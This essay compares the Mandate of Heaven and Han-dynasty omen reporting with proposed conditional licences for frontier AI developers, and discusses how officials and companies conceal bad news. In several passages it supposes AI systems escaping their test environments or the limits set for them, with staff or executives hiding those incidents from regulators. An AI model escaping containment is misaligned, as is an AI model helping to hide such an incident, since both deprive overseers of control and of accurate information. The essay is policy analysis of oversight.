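# Disasters as signs of misrule: what the Mandate of Heaven suggests for conditional licences to develop frontier AI

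## What is being compared: a ruler's mandate and a developer's licence

The Mandate of Heaven is a Chinese political doctrine about three thousand years old. It holds that Heaven grants the right to rule to a worthy ruler and can withdraw it from an unworthy one. In imperial China, officials and scholars read floods, droughts, earthquakes, comets and eclipses as omens, or signs of Heaven's opinion of the government.

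A conditional licence is permission that lasts only while its holder meets stated conditions. Some researchers and legislators want to require one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

A ruler's mandate and a developer's licence both make power depend on conduct, and treat bad events as evidence about that conduct. The bad events were disasters for an emperor, and would be incidents for a developer, in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes the limits set for it. In both cases, much of the information about these events has to come from people with good reasons to withhold it. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two, so this one is an exercise in reasoning and doesn't represent an established school of thought.

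### The Zhou claim

In the eleventh century BCE the Zhou, a state in the Wei River valley in the west of China, overthrew the Shang dynasty. Historians usually date the conquest to 1046 or 1045 BCE, but Khayutina (2021), in *The Beginning of Cultural Memory Production in China*, counts around thirty proposed dates and regards neither of the usual two as secure. King Wu of Zhou defeated the Shang, left a Shang prince as a puppet ruler, and appointed three of his brothers to supervise the prince. When Wu died, the prince and the three supervisors rebelled together. Another brother, the Duke of Zhou, led the campaign that defeated them and destroyed Shang for good.

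The Zhou then had to explain their victory, since the Shang had looked far mightier. Goldin sets out their answer in *Patterns of Thought in the Chinese Bronze Age*. Heaven, an irresistible ethical force, picks a virtuous person to govern on its behalf as the "Son of Heaven", and his descendants inherit the position. If he or any of them stops ruling with virtue, Heaven chooses another champion to overthrow him. In their account, the last Shang king had mistreated his subjects, so Heaven had appointed the Zhou to punish and replace him.

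Virtue here meant keeping up the sacrifices, working hard, staying sober and not abusing the weak. Goldin summarises the moral teaching as a command to limit one's pleasures.

The idea had roots among the Shang themselves. Their kings put questions to the spirits by scorching ox bones and turtle shells. In a few of the surviving records, the question is whether the high god, the Deity, had commanded enemies to attack. Goldin points out that the verb for these attacks means to correct or to punish. So some Shang diviners could already imagine an attack as a judgement on their own side.

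The Zhou made their case most fully in a speech to former Shang officers, whom they had moved to the new city of Luo. In James Legge's translation, the Chinese Text Project's *Numerous Officers*, the speaker says that a small state like Zhou would never have dared to aim at the throne, but Heaven "would not strengthen [the Shang's] misrule" and helped the Zhou instead. He then reminds the officers that their own dynasty began by replacing an earlier house, the Xia, which had grown dissolute. God first sent down corrections, and when the last Xia king ignored them, Heaven charged the founder of the Shang with removing him. The officers could hardly object to a principle under which their own kings had come to power. Goldin thinks the Zhou probably invented the Xia to make this argument.

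The Zhou acknowledged that the same reasoning applied to them. In the Chinese Text Project's *Announcement of the Duke of Shao*, an elder statesman warns the young Zhou king that he has inherited the mandate that the Xia and the Shang held and lost. (Legge's version gives the speech to the Duke of Shao; Cartwright, in *Mandate of Heaven*, gives it to the Duke of Zhou.) The speaker refuses to say that Heaven had allotted either dynasty a fixed number of years, and says that each lost the mandate early for lack of reverence. Another text of the period reads, in Goldin's translation, "the mandate is not constant". The mandate resembles a licence because it had no expiry date and the argument that justified taking power also set the terms for losing it.

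The original claim, though, was close to useless as a test of rulers. The Zhou announced it after they had won, and their victory was the main evidence for it. In the speech at Luo, they infer from the scale of the Shang's tribulations that "it must be that there was (there) what was not right". By that reasoning, every ruler who falls deserved to fall, and nobody can say beforehand which ruler will. A usable test needs signs that appear while the ruler is still on the throne. The scholar Dong Zhongshu supplied a theory of such signs in the second century BCE, under the Han dynasty.

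By then the doctrine had been through a long decline. Grundmann, in *Mandate of Heaven*, describes how rhetoric about one conquest grew into a moral theory of why dynasties change. But after the Zhou kings lost real authority in 771 BCE, many people came to doubt that an active Heaven guaranteed political order. Luo and Pines (2023), in *The Elusive Mandate of Heaven*, call the mandate in these centuries "an ideology in reserve", which the Han empire's ideologues rediscovered and revived. According to Cartwright, rulers kept claiming it into the nineteenth century.

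### Permission with conditions attached

The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines a licence broadly, to include any permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". Under the Act, licensing includes granting a licence, attaching conditions to it, suspending it and revoking it, so the power to withdraw permission is an ordinary part of licensing.

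The Act also limits that power. Under the National Archives' text, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence. It may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The Zhou account describes roughly the same sequence for the last king of the Xia, who received corrections and was removed when he ignored them.

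A conditional licence can be affected by what happens after it is granted, whereas a one-time approval depends only on the authority's initial examination of the applicant. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) treats authorisation as "a continuing state, not a one-time approval". Its proposed certificates would carry an expiry date, and the authority could suspend or revoke one after a serious incident. The proposal concerns the use of an AI system in a particular setting, such as a hospital, but a licence to train models could have the same form.

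A duty to disclose is weaker than either. The company needs nobody's permission to proceed and only has to publish certain things and report others. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this general kind, built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. An honest report may bring bad publicity or a lawsuit under a pure duty to disclose, but under a conditional licence it may end the company's right to operate.

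The usual argument for the stronger arrangement is that liability law acts after the harm, and the harms from advanced AI could be severe enough that this is too late. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, follows this reasoning and sketches several designs. A regulator could grant one licence before development begins and attach requirements that apply throughout development. Or it could license each stage separately, so that Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A licence for release alone would miss some dangers, since a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster during training.

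Smith also expects many models to show capabilities and faults after release that testing missed. A licence could therefore require the developer to keep monitoring the model and report what it finds. Incidents enter the scheme through these reports, and at this point they begin to resemble omens.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing licensing in stages. Governments often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained it, or even released it. They therefore use computing power as a proxy for danger, and apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. At first, a company would only notify the government of a training run above this threshold. Later it would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually it would need approval in advance, as a rocket launch does.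 Regulators could also eventually decide whether a model may be released, based on independent tests. To enforce these rules, governments could deny companies that refuse oversight access to advanced chips.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds a further argument for licensing, although it would start with supervision by contract. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move abroad. The paper therefore argues that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

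Smith raises several serious objections to licensing. Sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a few large companies, or halt progress for no good reason. Expertise in machine learning is mostly in industry and universities, so the regulator might not understand what it was licensing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that those who would rather regulate the uses of AI also complain of burdensome licensing regimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A licence of that kind would be more like the mandate, which belonged to a ruler and his house rather than to a single policy.

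OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but what agreement now exists centres on published safety frameworks. In the United States a licence for frontier development remains a proposal, although members of Congress have recently drafted bills that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) and block unsafe ones (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

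### The matching parts

| Part | Mandate of Heaven | Conditional licence |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the permission | The ruler and his dynasty | The frontier developer |
| Source of the permission | Heaven | The state, through a regulator |
| Signal | Omens, such as floods, droughts and eclipses | Incidents and the results of monitoring |
| Reader of the signal | The ruler, his ministers and scholars, and his rivals | The regulator |
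| Reporter | Officials, in memorials (written reports to the throne) | The developer itself |
| Penalty | Loss of the throne to a rival | Suspension or revocation |

The comparison is closer in some rows than in others. Heaven granted the mandate but never announced its decisions, so people had to infer them, and several of those people wanted the throne. A regulator is an identifiable body that both grants the licence and interprets the signals. It follows a set procedure, and a court can usually review its decisions.

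Heaven also did not need officials to report misrule. In the *Announcement of the Duke of Shao*, people suffering under the last Shang king carry their children and cry out directly to Heaven, which takes pity on them, even though the regime catches those who try to flee. A regulator knows only what the company reports, what its own inspectors find, and what leaks.

Conquest is far more violent than the loss of a licence, but both penalties harm innocent people. Goldin observes that the Zhou doctrine involved collective punishment, because a whole population suffered conquest for the misdeeds of its king. A regulator that revokes a licence also hurts staff and customers who did nothing wrong, and it will know this when it decides.

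### Concealment from the ruler and concealment by the ruler

News of a disaster could stop at two quite different places in the Chinese system.

News of trouble could fail to reach the emperor. Cartwright notes that the realm was so large that even an autocratic emperor relied on advisers to keep him informed. The people who governed for him also held their positions only as long as he allowed it. Goldin describes how the early Zhou kings gave lesser mandates to kinsmen and allies, and later emperors appointed officials. A local official who reported trouble in his district risked being blamed for it, so he might prefer to say nothing. The equivalent in a company is a team that discovers a model has got out of its test environment and does not tell the executives, perhaps because the launch is a week away.

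The court could also learn of something and keep it from the realm. The early sources show courts managing the record, though they do not show a court hiding a flood. Goldin notes that bronze inscriptions sometimes misrepresented inconvenient facts outright. Khayutina finds that the royal house played down King Cheng in its story of the founding, even though the Zhou completed the conquest in his reign. Shang divination records very rarely include a wrong prediction, possibly because the court thought its misses unfit to write down. In one partial miss that did survive, the king forecast rain for a particular day of the ten-day week, and it rained on four other days. The equivalent in a company is that executives know about an incident and do not tell the regulator.

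The two kinds of concealment need different remedies. An emperor whose officials deceive him has some reason to stop the deception, as do company leaders who want to know what their models are doing, though some leaders would rather not know. But when the ruler or the company is hiding the news, only an outsider can fix the problem.

It is hard for a regulator to tell whether executives are withholding incidents or were never told about them. Suppose staff notice 100 incidents in a year and tell executives about 60, and the executives report half of those to the regulator. The regulator receives 30 reports, the same number it would receive if staff had told executives about only 30 incidents and the executives had reported them all. Punishing the executives makes sense in the first case, but in the second they reported everything they knew.

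The comparison could still fail because floods and AI incidents have different causes. An emperor might have neglected the dykes, but he did not cause the rain. A developer trains the model, sets its limits and chooses when to release it, so it largely causes any incident, even when an outside attacker or a reckless user contributed. At first glance, an incident should therefore be better evidence about a developer than a flood was about an emperor.

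A ruler's disasters were more visible than a developer's. An official could misreport a flood to the capital or delay the news, but the people in its path knew about it. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment on a company's own servers and an engineer shuts it down within the hour, the only trace may be a log file that belongs to the company.

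## How a disaster became a charge against the ruler

Under the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE), officials and scholars developed a routine for working out what the emperor had done wrong when a disaster such as a flood occurred, since the disaster alone did not identify the fault. Someone observed a strange or harmful event and recorded it. An official or scholar then matched it to a fault in government and set out the charge in a memorial to the emperor, who decided how to answer.

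### From the event to the memorial

The court employed specialists to watch the sky and report what they saw. Their field was wider than modern astronomy. In *The Rhetoric and Ritual of Celestial Signs in Early Imperial China*, Chapman (2015) explains that the Han grouped comets and planets with odd clouds, rainbows and unseasonable weather, and could also treat an earthquake as a sign from Heaven.

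The historian de Crespigny, in *Portents of protest in the Later Han Dynasty*, finds that an omen had only two essential requirements: something in nature had to seem disturbed, and someone had to report it to the emperor in suitable terms. Astronomers could see all five naked-eye planets for most of every year, so a writer could pick the movements that suited his argument.

Readers used the classics to match an event to a fault. A favourite was the "Great Plan", a chapter of the *Documents* that names five things a ruler must get right: his bearing, speech, sight, hearing and thought. Han scholars assigned each of these a season, a material and a planet, so that trouble with Jupiter, for instance, pointed to the ruler's bearing. In the first century CE, the historian Ban Gu used this scheme to compile a catalogue of about four hundred anomalies. According to Hogue's *Historians of Abnormality*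 (2023), Ban Gu tried to show that the details of each event varied with the kind and size of the failing behind it.

Ban Gu already knew how the events he wrote about had turned out. Officials writing memorials did not, and Chapman finds that they did not read omens by a fixed code. They looked for what was wrong at court, argued that it had caused the omen, and claimed that the omen and the danger it foretold would disappear if the emperor corrected the fault. A memorial had little point without the second claim, because an emperor who could do nothing had no reason to listen.

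Zhou Ju used this method in a memorial on a severe drought in 134 CE. He first argued that ritual alone would not end it, and retold an old story in which a duke wants to sacrifice to the river god for rain. The duke's minister objects that the god rules the waters and has fish for subjects, so he must want rain as much as anyone and cannot be causing the drought. Zhou Ju blamed the court, saying that the emperor and some of his eunuchs kept so many women shut away that people were missing the proper time for marriage. He argued that this blocked yin and yang, the complementary forces that Han thinkers saw throughout nature, and that the blockage put wind and rain out of season and led to drought. He told the emperor to send away the women he did not favour, free people who had been unjustly imprisoned, and spend less on banquets.

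Some of these arguments were partly sound. Around 82 CE Wei Biao blamed a cold summer on harsh punishments and greedy officials, which could not have caused it. But he also complained that officials were taking up time farmers needed for their crops, and that would have hurt the harvest in any weather.

### Dong Zhongshu's scale of warnings

The best-known theory behind such charges came from Dong Zhongshu. In about 134 BCE, Emperor Wu sent perhaps a hundred nominated scholars written questions about good government, including what causes disasters and anomalies. In the Chinese Text Project's *Biography of Dong Zhongshu*, from the dynasty's official history, the emperor tells the scholars to hide nothing and promises to read their answers himself.

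Dong replied that Heaven acts in stages. When a ruling house has lost the proper way of governing and is close to collapse, Heaven "first sends forth disasters and calamities to warn them", in Chapman's translation. If the rulers fail to examine themselves, Heaven sends anomalies to frighten them. Ruin follows only if they still refuse to change. Dong took this as proof of Heaven's goodwill, because a hostile Heaven would not have warned them.

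The same scale appears in the *Chunqiu fanlu*, or *Luxuriant Gems of the Spring and Autumn*, a collection traditionally credited to Dong. Kim (2023), in *Disaster, Heaven, and Political Responsibility*, quotes the short version: "Natural disasters are Heaven's warnings [while] bizarre events are Heaven's threats." Scholars doubt that Dong wrote all of the book, and Kim refers at one point to its "authors". But the official history also gives the scale in Dong's answers to the emperor, so attributing it to him does not depend on who wrote the book.

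In Dong's sequence of signs, a flood that drowned thousands could count as a first warning, while a bizarre event that hurt nobody came later and was the graver sign. A regulator would normally treat the more harmful event as more serious, though it might make an exception for a near miss that revealed a dangerous fault.

Dong also combined two accounts of how bad government produced bad omens. In one, Heaven watches the ruler and deliberately sends him signs. In the other, omens arise through something closer to a physical process. Unjust punishments create a malevolent form of *qi*, the vital energy that Han thinkers believed ran through people and nature alike. This *qi* builds up among the people while resentment grows above them, until yin and yang fall into disorder and monstrosities appear. In this second account, omens are symptoms of bad government rather than messages about it.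 AI incidents can only be symptoms, so a regulator has to trace the mechanism behind them instead of looking for an intended meaning.

Kim points out that Dong's scale protected dynasties as well as threatening them. Some heirs in any ruling family were bound to govern badly, and no dynasty could have lasted if every lapse had ended its mandate. The scale's stages gave a bad ruler time to reform. They also weakened the case of any ambitious minister who claimed the throne because he was the better man, since the ruling house had to ignore repeated warnings before it lost the mandate.

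American licensing law has a similar interval, but an agency must normally state the facts it relies on. Heaven never specified the offence, so the emperor relied on the officials who wrote to him to identify it.

Another weakness of the scale was that nobody could be sure what a year without disasters meant. Emperor Wu and Dong both took good omens as evidence of good rule, and Dong's reply was partly meant to explain why none had appeared. But Gu Yong, a provincial governor, warned a later emperor in 12 BCE that a ruler who never reforms eventually receives no more warnings, because Heaven has transferred the mandate to someone else. So such a year could mean that all was well or that the dynasty was finished. A few thinkers, including Xunzi and Wang Chong, denied that Heaven responded to rulers at all.

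### Mencius and the bad year

Dong held the ruler responsible for a disaster because he believed the ruler had caused it. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, held rulers responsible without claiming that they had caused the disasters.

King Hui of Liang complained to Mencius that his state's population was not growing, even though he moved people and grain between districts whenever a harvest failed. Mencius answered that the king's dogs and pigs were eating food fit for people while people starved on the roads, and that when they died, the king said, "It was not I; it was the year." Mencius compared him to a man who stabs someone and then blames the weapon.

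Kim reads this as a theory of responsibility without causation. Unlike a private person, a ruler cannot fairly refuse blame for something beyond his control, because his office exists to look after the people, and that duty continues during a drought.

On a less radical reading of the passage, King Hui did not cause the bad harvest, but he did cause some of the deaths, because he could have handed out the food his animals were eating. Kim partly supports this reading when he says that a ruler should investigate how his apparent bad luck is connected to his own failures. On either reading, Mencius was less interested in the cause of the drought than in what the king did about the hunger.

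Kim thinks Mencius never properly explained why kings should accept blame for the weather, when most kings of his day had inherited their thrones and had no special virtue. Dong's theory supplied an explanation by making the weather the king's fault. Yet Dong showed little interest in measuring how much a given misdeed had contributed to a given disaster. The *Chunqiu fanlu* gives practical advice for disasters that strike in spring: let farmers get on with their seasonal work, avoid heavy taxes, relax prohibitions, pardon minor offences and release prisoners.

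If an outside attacker stole a developer's model and used it to shut down a hospital, a regulator who followed Dong would have to decide whether the developer's own conduct had caused the shutdown, which could take years of argument. A regulator who followed Mencius could ask straight away whether the developer had warned the hospital and helped to repair the damage. The second question is easier to answer, but the answer is weaker evidence of whether the next model will be safe.

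### How emperors answered

Emperors were accepting blame for omens before Dong wrote to Emperor Wu. In 178 BCE, after a solar eclipse, Emperor Wen declared in an edict that Heaven sends such signs when a ruler lacks virtue or governs unfairly. He blamed himself and asked his subjects to tell him what he had failed to notice. He also called for upright men who would criticise him frankly, and ordered officials to cut labour service and expenses.

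This was a self-blame edict, and it contained most of the responses that later officials would demand. After an eclipse in 2 BCE, Kong Guang asked for lower taxes, lighter punishments and better appointments. Gu Yong had already pressed for similar measures, along with relief for flooded districts and an end to travel restrictions so that people could leave. Measures like these helped people whether or not misrule had caused the disaster, which is probably the best thing about the system.

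Apologising was easier for an emperor than governing differently. Emperor Huan, who reigned from 146 CE, occasionally issued edicts of self-examination, but de Crespigny finds that he made no real change to his policies.

The emperor could also let someone else take the blame. In the early second century CE the court blamed Chen Bao, one of its highest ministers, for an earthquake and dismissed him. A colleague, Chen Zhong, protested in a memorial that began with the familiar argument that when the wrong people hold high office, administration falls into disorder, yin and yang are disturbed, and monstrosities appear. He meant that dismissing good men like Chen Bao was the real cause of the trouble. Chapman notes the irony that an enemy of Chen Bao could have used the same argument to have him dismissed.

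Han writers admired Duke Jing, the ruler of Song, for refusing to deflect danger from himself. When Mars appeared in the part of the sky that corresponded to his state, he could have shifted the danger onto his chief minister, his subjects or the harvest, but he turned down all three. The story was popular in memorials to the throne, perhaps because the men who wrote them could easily imagine themselves in the minister's place.

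Dismissing a minister after a disaster can be right, since chief ministers ran much of the government and some ran it badly. A company that dismisses its head of safety after an incident may likewise be removing the cause, or it may be protecting the executives who overruled that person, and an outsider who knows only about the dismissal cannot tell which.

### Xiang Kai's memorials of 166 CE

Emperor Huan came to the throne as a child. His relatives by marriage, led by the general Liang Ji, controlled the government until 159, when the emperor overthrew them with the help of the palace eunuchs. He then favoured the eunuchs and their families, which angered many officials, landowners and students.

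By the summer of 166 the quarrel had turned violent. Cheng Jin, who governed the region of Nanyang, had arrested a merchant who supplied trinkets to the palace and was protected by the eunuchs. An imperial amnesty required the man's release, but Cheng Jin executed him anyway and killed more than two hundred of his relatives and retainers. Liu Zhi, the governor of Taiyuan, defied another amnesty by executing a eunuch. The emperor sentenced both governors to death.

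Xiang Kai, a scholar who had never held office, travelled to the capital, Luoyang, and submitted a memorial. De Crespigny's full translation shows how many omens he cited.

| Omen | Xiang Kai's reading |
|---|---|
| Jupiter lingered among the stars of the heavenly court | Jupiter loves life, so the executions were too severe |
| Venus disturbed the star of the king of heaven and a smaller star beside it, one of his sons | The emperor would have no heir |
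| A bitter winter withered cypress and bamboo by the city walls | The emperor would die within three years |
| Frost, hail and thunderstorms struck in spring and summer | Powerful subjects flaunted their position, and punishments were cruel |
| A dragon several hundred feet long lay dead on a mountain | Similar reports had come before the fall of earlier rulers |
| Meteorites fell near the imperial tombs | The emperor would die or a rebellion would break out |
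| The Yellow River ran clear | Regional lords wanted to become emperor |
| The gates of the Imperial University collapsed | Learning and civilisation were in decline |

The charges were more concrete than the omens. Xiang Kai accused the emperor of condemning the two governors because of the eunuchs' slanders, and of killing two other men, Li Yun and Du Zhong, for their honest advice. An old statute required local officials to hold condemned prisoners until winter and get the capital's consent before executing them. Xiang Kai complained that officials no longer did this, and that many innocent people died as a result. He added that the palace held thousands of women and that he had not heard of any being pregnant.

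Nobody acted on the memorial. About ten days later he sent a blunter one. He wrote that the stars that stood for eunuchs were in the heavenly market, not the heavenly palace, so eunuchs should not hold high office. He suggested that the emperor's fondness for them might explain his lack of an heir. He also mocked the emperor for sacrificing to the Buddha while ignoring Buddhist teaching on desire and killing.

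This time the imperial secretariat summoned him for questioning. Its officials, who knew what the eunuchs wanted, accused him of twisting the meaning of the stars to fit his private opinions. The investigators urged the emperor to execute him. Emperor Huan found his language far too outspoken, but noted that he had relied throughout on signs from Heaven, and sentenced him to a short term of convict labour.

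The omens gave Xiang Kai some protection but did not help the two governors he was defending. The government executed both at the end of the year.

Emperor Huan died about three years after the bitter winter and left no son. Under his successor, the court decided that Xiang Kai had been right and offered him a post, which he declined. His prediction is less impressive than it looks, because the emperor's sons had already died one after another when he wrote, and many events could have fulfilled a forecast of death or rebellion. De Crespigny also notes that Xiang Kai made much of Jupiter's backward movement, which happens every year and should not have surprised any trained astronomer. His complaints about executions without review were worth investigating, and Jupiter's movement had no bearing on how serious they were.

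### One omen, opposite lessons

A clear Yellow River was normally a good omen, and Xiang Kai himself quoted a saying that when it runs clear, the empire will have peace. But he argued that a good omen in a time of disease and uncanny events was out of place, and therefore alarming.

Eclipses were just as open to interpretation. The sun stood for the ruler and the moon for his ministers, so an eclipse usually meant that ministers were taking power that belonged to the throne. Ding Hong argued this in 92 CE, and an emperor who believed him would curb his ministers. But in 31 CE, Zheng Xing had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, because recent eclipses had tended to come earlier than expected, on the last day of the lunar month instead of the first. He took this to mean that the moon was hurrying, as ministers do when a high-handed ruler frightens them, so an emperor who believed him would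 listen to his ministers more.

Who was blamed for an omen often depended on the loyalties of the person interpreting it. Halley's Comet appeared in 12 BCE, during the reign of Emperor Cheng, when his mother's family, the Wangs, dominated the government. Gu Yong, whom the Wangs protected, blamed the emperor's drinking companions and favourite women. Two years later Liu Xiang cited many of the same omens, and Ban Gu understood him to be criticizing the Wangs. Chapman concludes that factional loyalty determined whom each man blamed.

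Those who interpreted disasters could also excuse a ruler they admired. Gongsun Hong, a rival of Dong's, had to explain to Emperor Wu why the virtuous founder of the Shang dynasty had suffered a drought. He said the drought was left over from the tyrant who ruled before the founder.

A single omen proved little, so de Crespigny gives more weight to the number reported. He counts 57 unfavourable omens in the thirteen years to 159, while Liang Ji was in control, and 60 in the next eight years, under Emperor Huan's personal rule. The yearly rate rose from about 4.4 to 7.5. He treats the figures as a rough measure of how officials felt about the government, since unusual natural events are unlikely to have become so much more frequent in 160.

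The low figures for Liang Ji's last years are harder to interpret. De Crespigny takes them as a sign that officials had come to accept him. But in 158 Chen Shou, the official in charge of astronomical records, read an eclipse as a warning about Liang Ji, and Liang Ji had him imprisoned and killed. Other observers may have kept quiet because they were content, or because they had heard about Chen Shou.

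After fires at two shrines to the dynasty's founder, Dong Zhongshu drafted an interpretation at home but did not submit it. According to the Chinese Text Project, a jealous visitor named Zhufu Yan stole the draft and gave it to Emperor Wu. The emperor showed it to a group of scholars, and one of Dong's pupils, who did not know his teacher had written it, called it extremely foolish. The authorities sentenced Dong to death. The emperor pardoned him, but Dong never dared to speak about disasters and anomalies again.

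## How officials hid, delayed and invented bad news

Dong Zhongshu was nearly executed for interpreting real fires. Other officials had to decide whether to report an event at all, and some reported events that had never happened. Historians can now detect some of these omissions and inventions, because they can calculate the positions of the sun, moon and planets on any date in the Han dynasty. They can't check reports of floods and harvests this way, so they know mainly about the cases that someone exposed at the time.

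### Mars in the Heart

In 7 BCE, Emperor Cheng's court received a report that Mars had halted in the Heart, a group of three stars in Scorpius. Astrologers took the middle star for the emperor and the other two for princes. Chang and Huang (1990) explain in *Politics Under the Influence of Astronomy in Ancient China* that the sign meant either the emperor's death or the chancellor's fall. Emperor Cheng chose the second reading and forced Zhai Fangjin, who had been chancellor for about nine years, to kill himself. Liu (2020) notes in *Sky Signal* that the emperor still died within a month.

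Chang and Huang calculated that Mars was between Corvus and Virgo at the time, nowhere near Scorpius, so they conclude that someone made up the report for political ends. According to Ouyang (歐陽, 2024), in *隱沒於星光後的天文黑暗史*, Zhai had offended many people by enforcing the law strictly, and officials who knew the stars said that a minister ought to bear this disaster.

Zhai knew astrology, so it is odd that he did not point out that Mars was elsewhere. Chang and Huang suggest that people may not have questioned the report because they thought Heaven could move a planet off its predicted course. The story of Duke Jing would have encouraged this belief. In it, Mars leaves the Heart on the same night that the duke refuses to pass the danger to anyone else. Anyone who believed the story could see Mars outside the Heart and still accept that it had been there the night before.

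The report of Mars in the Heart may instead have been an honest mistake. Ouyang reports that Liu Ciyuan and Wu Limin recalculated the planet's path in 2008 and found that, in the year of the supposed omen, Mars passed within 0.2 degrees of a star in Virgo that Chinese astronomers called a senior minister. The original wording does not clearly name the Heart, and a later writer may have confused the event with a real visit to the Heart two years afterwards. In that case the observers told the truth, and Zhai's enemies only had to exploit it. The calculation shows that Mars was not in the Heart, but not who first wrote that it was, or when.

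In 1991 Huang Yi-long recalculated every instance of Mars standing in the Heart that he found in the official dynastic histories. *Remarks on the Source, Selection, Reliability, and Function of the Non-terrestrial Events* (Morgan 2017) reports that 17 of the 23 recorded cases never happened. Mars actually stood in the Heart about forty times over the period, so the histories recorded at most six of about forty real events.

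Liu and Wu later collected 25 entries and found more than half of them wrong, but Liu notes that the errors include dates a few years out and copying mistakes as well as inventions. Scholars still disagree about how many were political, though some plainly served an argument. In the third century, when three states each claimed to be the legitimate successor of the Han, the emperor of Wei asked the official Huang Quan how to tell which claim was right. Huang Quan answered that Mars had stood in the Heart and the previous Wei emperor had died, while the other two rulers were unharmed, so Heaven evidently regarded Wei's ruler as the real one. Ouyang notes that Mars had not actually stood in the Heart.

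Huang Yi-long argues that historians also sometimes invented celestial signs, to make one great event echo an earlier one. His figures therefore include both lies told to reigning emperors and signs that historians added later, and only the lies told to emperors could have misled them.

### Eclipses

The eclipse records are much better. Pankenier (2012), in *On the Reliability of Han Dynasty Solar Eclipse Records*, checked all 127 dated solar eclipses in the main Han histories against modern calculations. He found many copying errors and a few entries that were simply wrong, but none that he could prove anyone had falsified for political reasons.

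Li (李, 2015), in *两汉《五行志》中的日食记录研究*, rates the records less favourably. Of 126 eclipses recorded in the Han treatises on omens, Li finds that 88, or 70%, were visible, usually from the capital. Another 21 match no eclipse, and the rest were out of sight of the capital or happened before sunrise or after sunset. The two studies probably differ mainly in how much copying error they allow for.

Such an error may explain the imperial annals' only entry for 201 CE, an eclipse in the third month, when none took place. Morgan lists a real eclipse in the second month, on a day with the same name in the sixty-day cycle that Chinese calendars used. A copyist could have produced the false record without any political motive by writing "three" for "two", a difference of one stroke.

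Morgan's larger check covers the 72 eclipses in the master list for the Later Han. Sixty-four match real eclipses exactly. Of the other eight, four came from the provinces, three look like copying errors, and one has no obvious explanation or purpose.

Faking an eclipse was dangerous. Pankenier cites the historian Homer Dubs, who found that falsely reporting an omen was a capital crime and that the government executed one high official for inventing a fire in government buildings. Faking an eclipse was also difficult, because anyone outdoors could notice a large one, whereas few people knew where Mars ought to be. This may be why the eclipse record is so much more reliable, though Huang Yi-long's count also covers later dynasties.

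The most suspicious Han case is an eclipse recorded for 186 BCE, when the unpopular Empress Dowager Lü ruled. Dubs thought officials had made it up to warn her. Pankenier, following the historian Martin Kern, thinks somebody added it to the record long afterwards, because Sima Qian, who wrote about 100 BCE, mentions only the real eclipse of 181 BCE. The empress told her attendants of that eclipse, "this is because of me".

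Omissions are harder to judge than inventions. Dubs found that the Former Han histories record 55 of the 83 eclipses that people in the capital could have seen. They include every obvious eclipse for more than half a century at a time but miss whole groups in other periods, which might be a sign of suppression. But Morgan finds that the Later Han list misses only nine of the 71 eclipses that were potentially visible from Luoyang, the capital, and five of those nine covered at most about 3% of the sun. Seven of the eclipses it does list should have been easy to see from Luoyang but are recorded only from provincial reports, which suggests that it was cloudy there. The court probably would not have kept those reports if it had wanted to hide the eclipses.

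### Counting omens by reign

In 1950, Hans Bielenstein tried to use statistics to detect selective reporting. He counted the omens recorded for each reign in the history of the Former Han and compared the total with the reign's length. He took a high rate as a sign that officials disliked the ruler, as de Crespigny later did for Emperor Huan. He thought officials seldom invented omens, but chose how many odd events to mention.

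By Bielenstein's figures, which de Crespigny cites for comparison, the Former Han average was about two omens a year. Leaving out eclipses, the rate reached 3.1 a year under Emperor Ai, whom de Crespigny calls incompetent, and the usurper Wang Mang's worst year had six omens. But Ai reigned for only about six years, so his rate is based on roughly twenty omens, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

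Pankenier once accepted Bielenstein's conclusion but now rejects it, for reasons he takes from Kern. Bielenstein counted bad omens but ignored good ones, so a period with many reports of every kind could look like a hostile one. He also treated each reign as a single unit, although court practice could change within it. The most serious problem is that scholars often decided an event had been an omen decades after it happened, so they could not have meant it as a warning to an emperor who had since died.

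Reporting habits also changed between dynasties. De Crespigny finds more than 130 omens from Emperor An's eighteen-year reign, over seven a year, and links many of them to a long rebellion in the north-west. By Former Han standards, nearly any emperor of that period would look detested. It is safer to compare two short periods under the same officials, as de Crespigny did with the years before and after 159, but the later interpretations remain a problem.

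People may also have staged some of the events that were accurately reported. De Crespigny noticed clusters of fires in the palace and at the imperial tombs after 160, and suspects that people set some of them to create omens.

### Good omens for Wang Mang

False good news was safer to send than false bad news, and it could advance the sender's career. According to *The Influence of Chenwei on Han Dynasty Literature and Literary Theory* (Zhang, 2022), scholars who used prophecies and omens in politics before about 7 BCE tended to criticise the government, and many were ignored, expelled, imprisoned or condemned to death. Wang Mang, who dominated the court from 1 BCE and took the throne in 9 CE, wanted proof that Heaven had chosen him, and he gave offices and titles to scholars who supplied it.

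The *History of the Former Han* describes how this worked. In 1 CE Wang Mang prompted provincial officials to have a distant people present a white pheasant, a famous sign of virtuous rule. Five years later, workers dredging a well brought up a white stone with red writing that told him to become emperor. Then a student named Ai Zhang made a bronze casket containing what purported to be Heaven's orders. The orders named eleven men for high office, including Ai Zhang and two people he had invented, Wang Xing and Wang Sheng, whose given names together mean "flourishing". Wang Mang had his staff find real men with those names, and he appointed a former gate clerk and a cake seller to high office.

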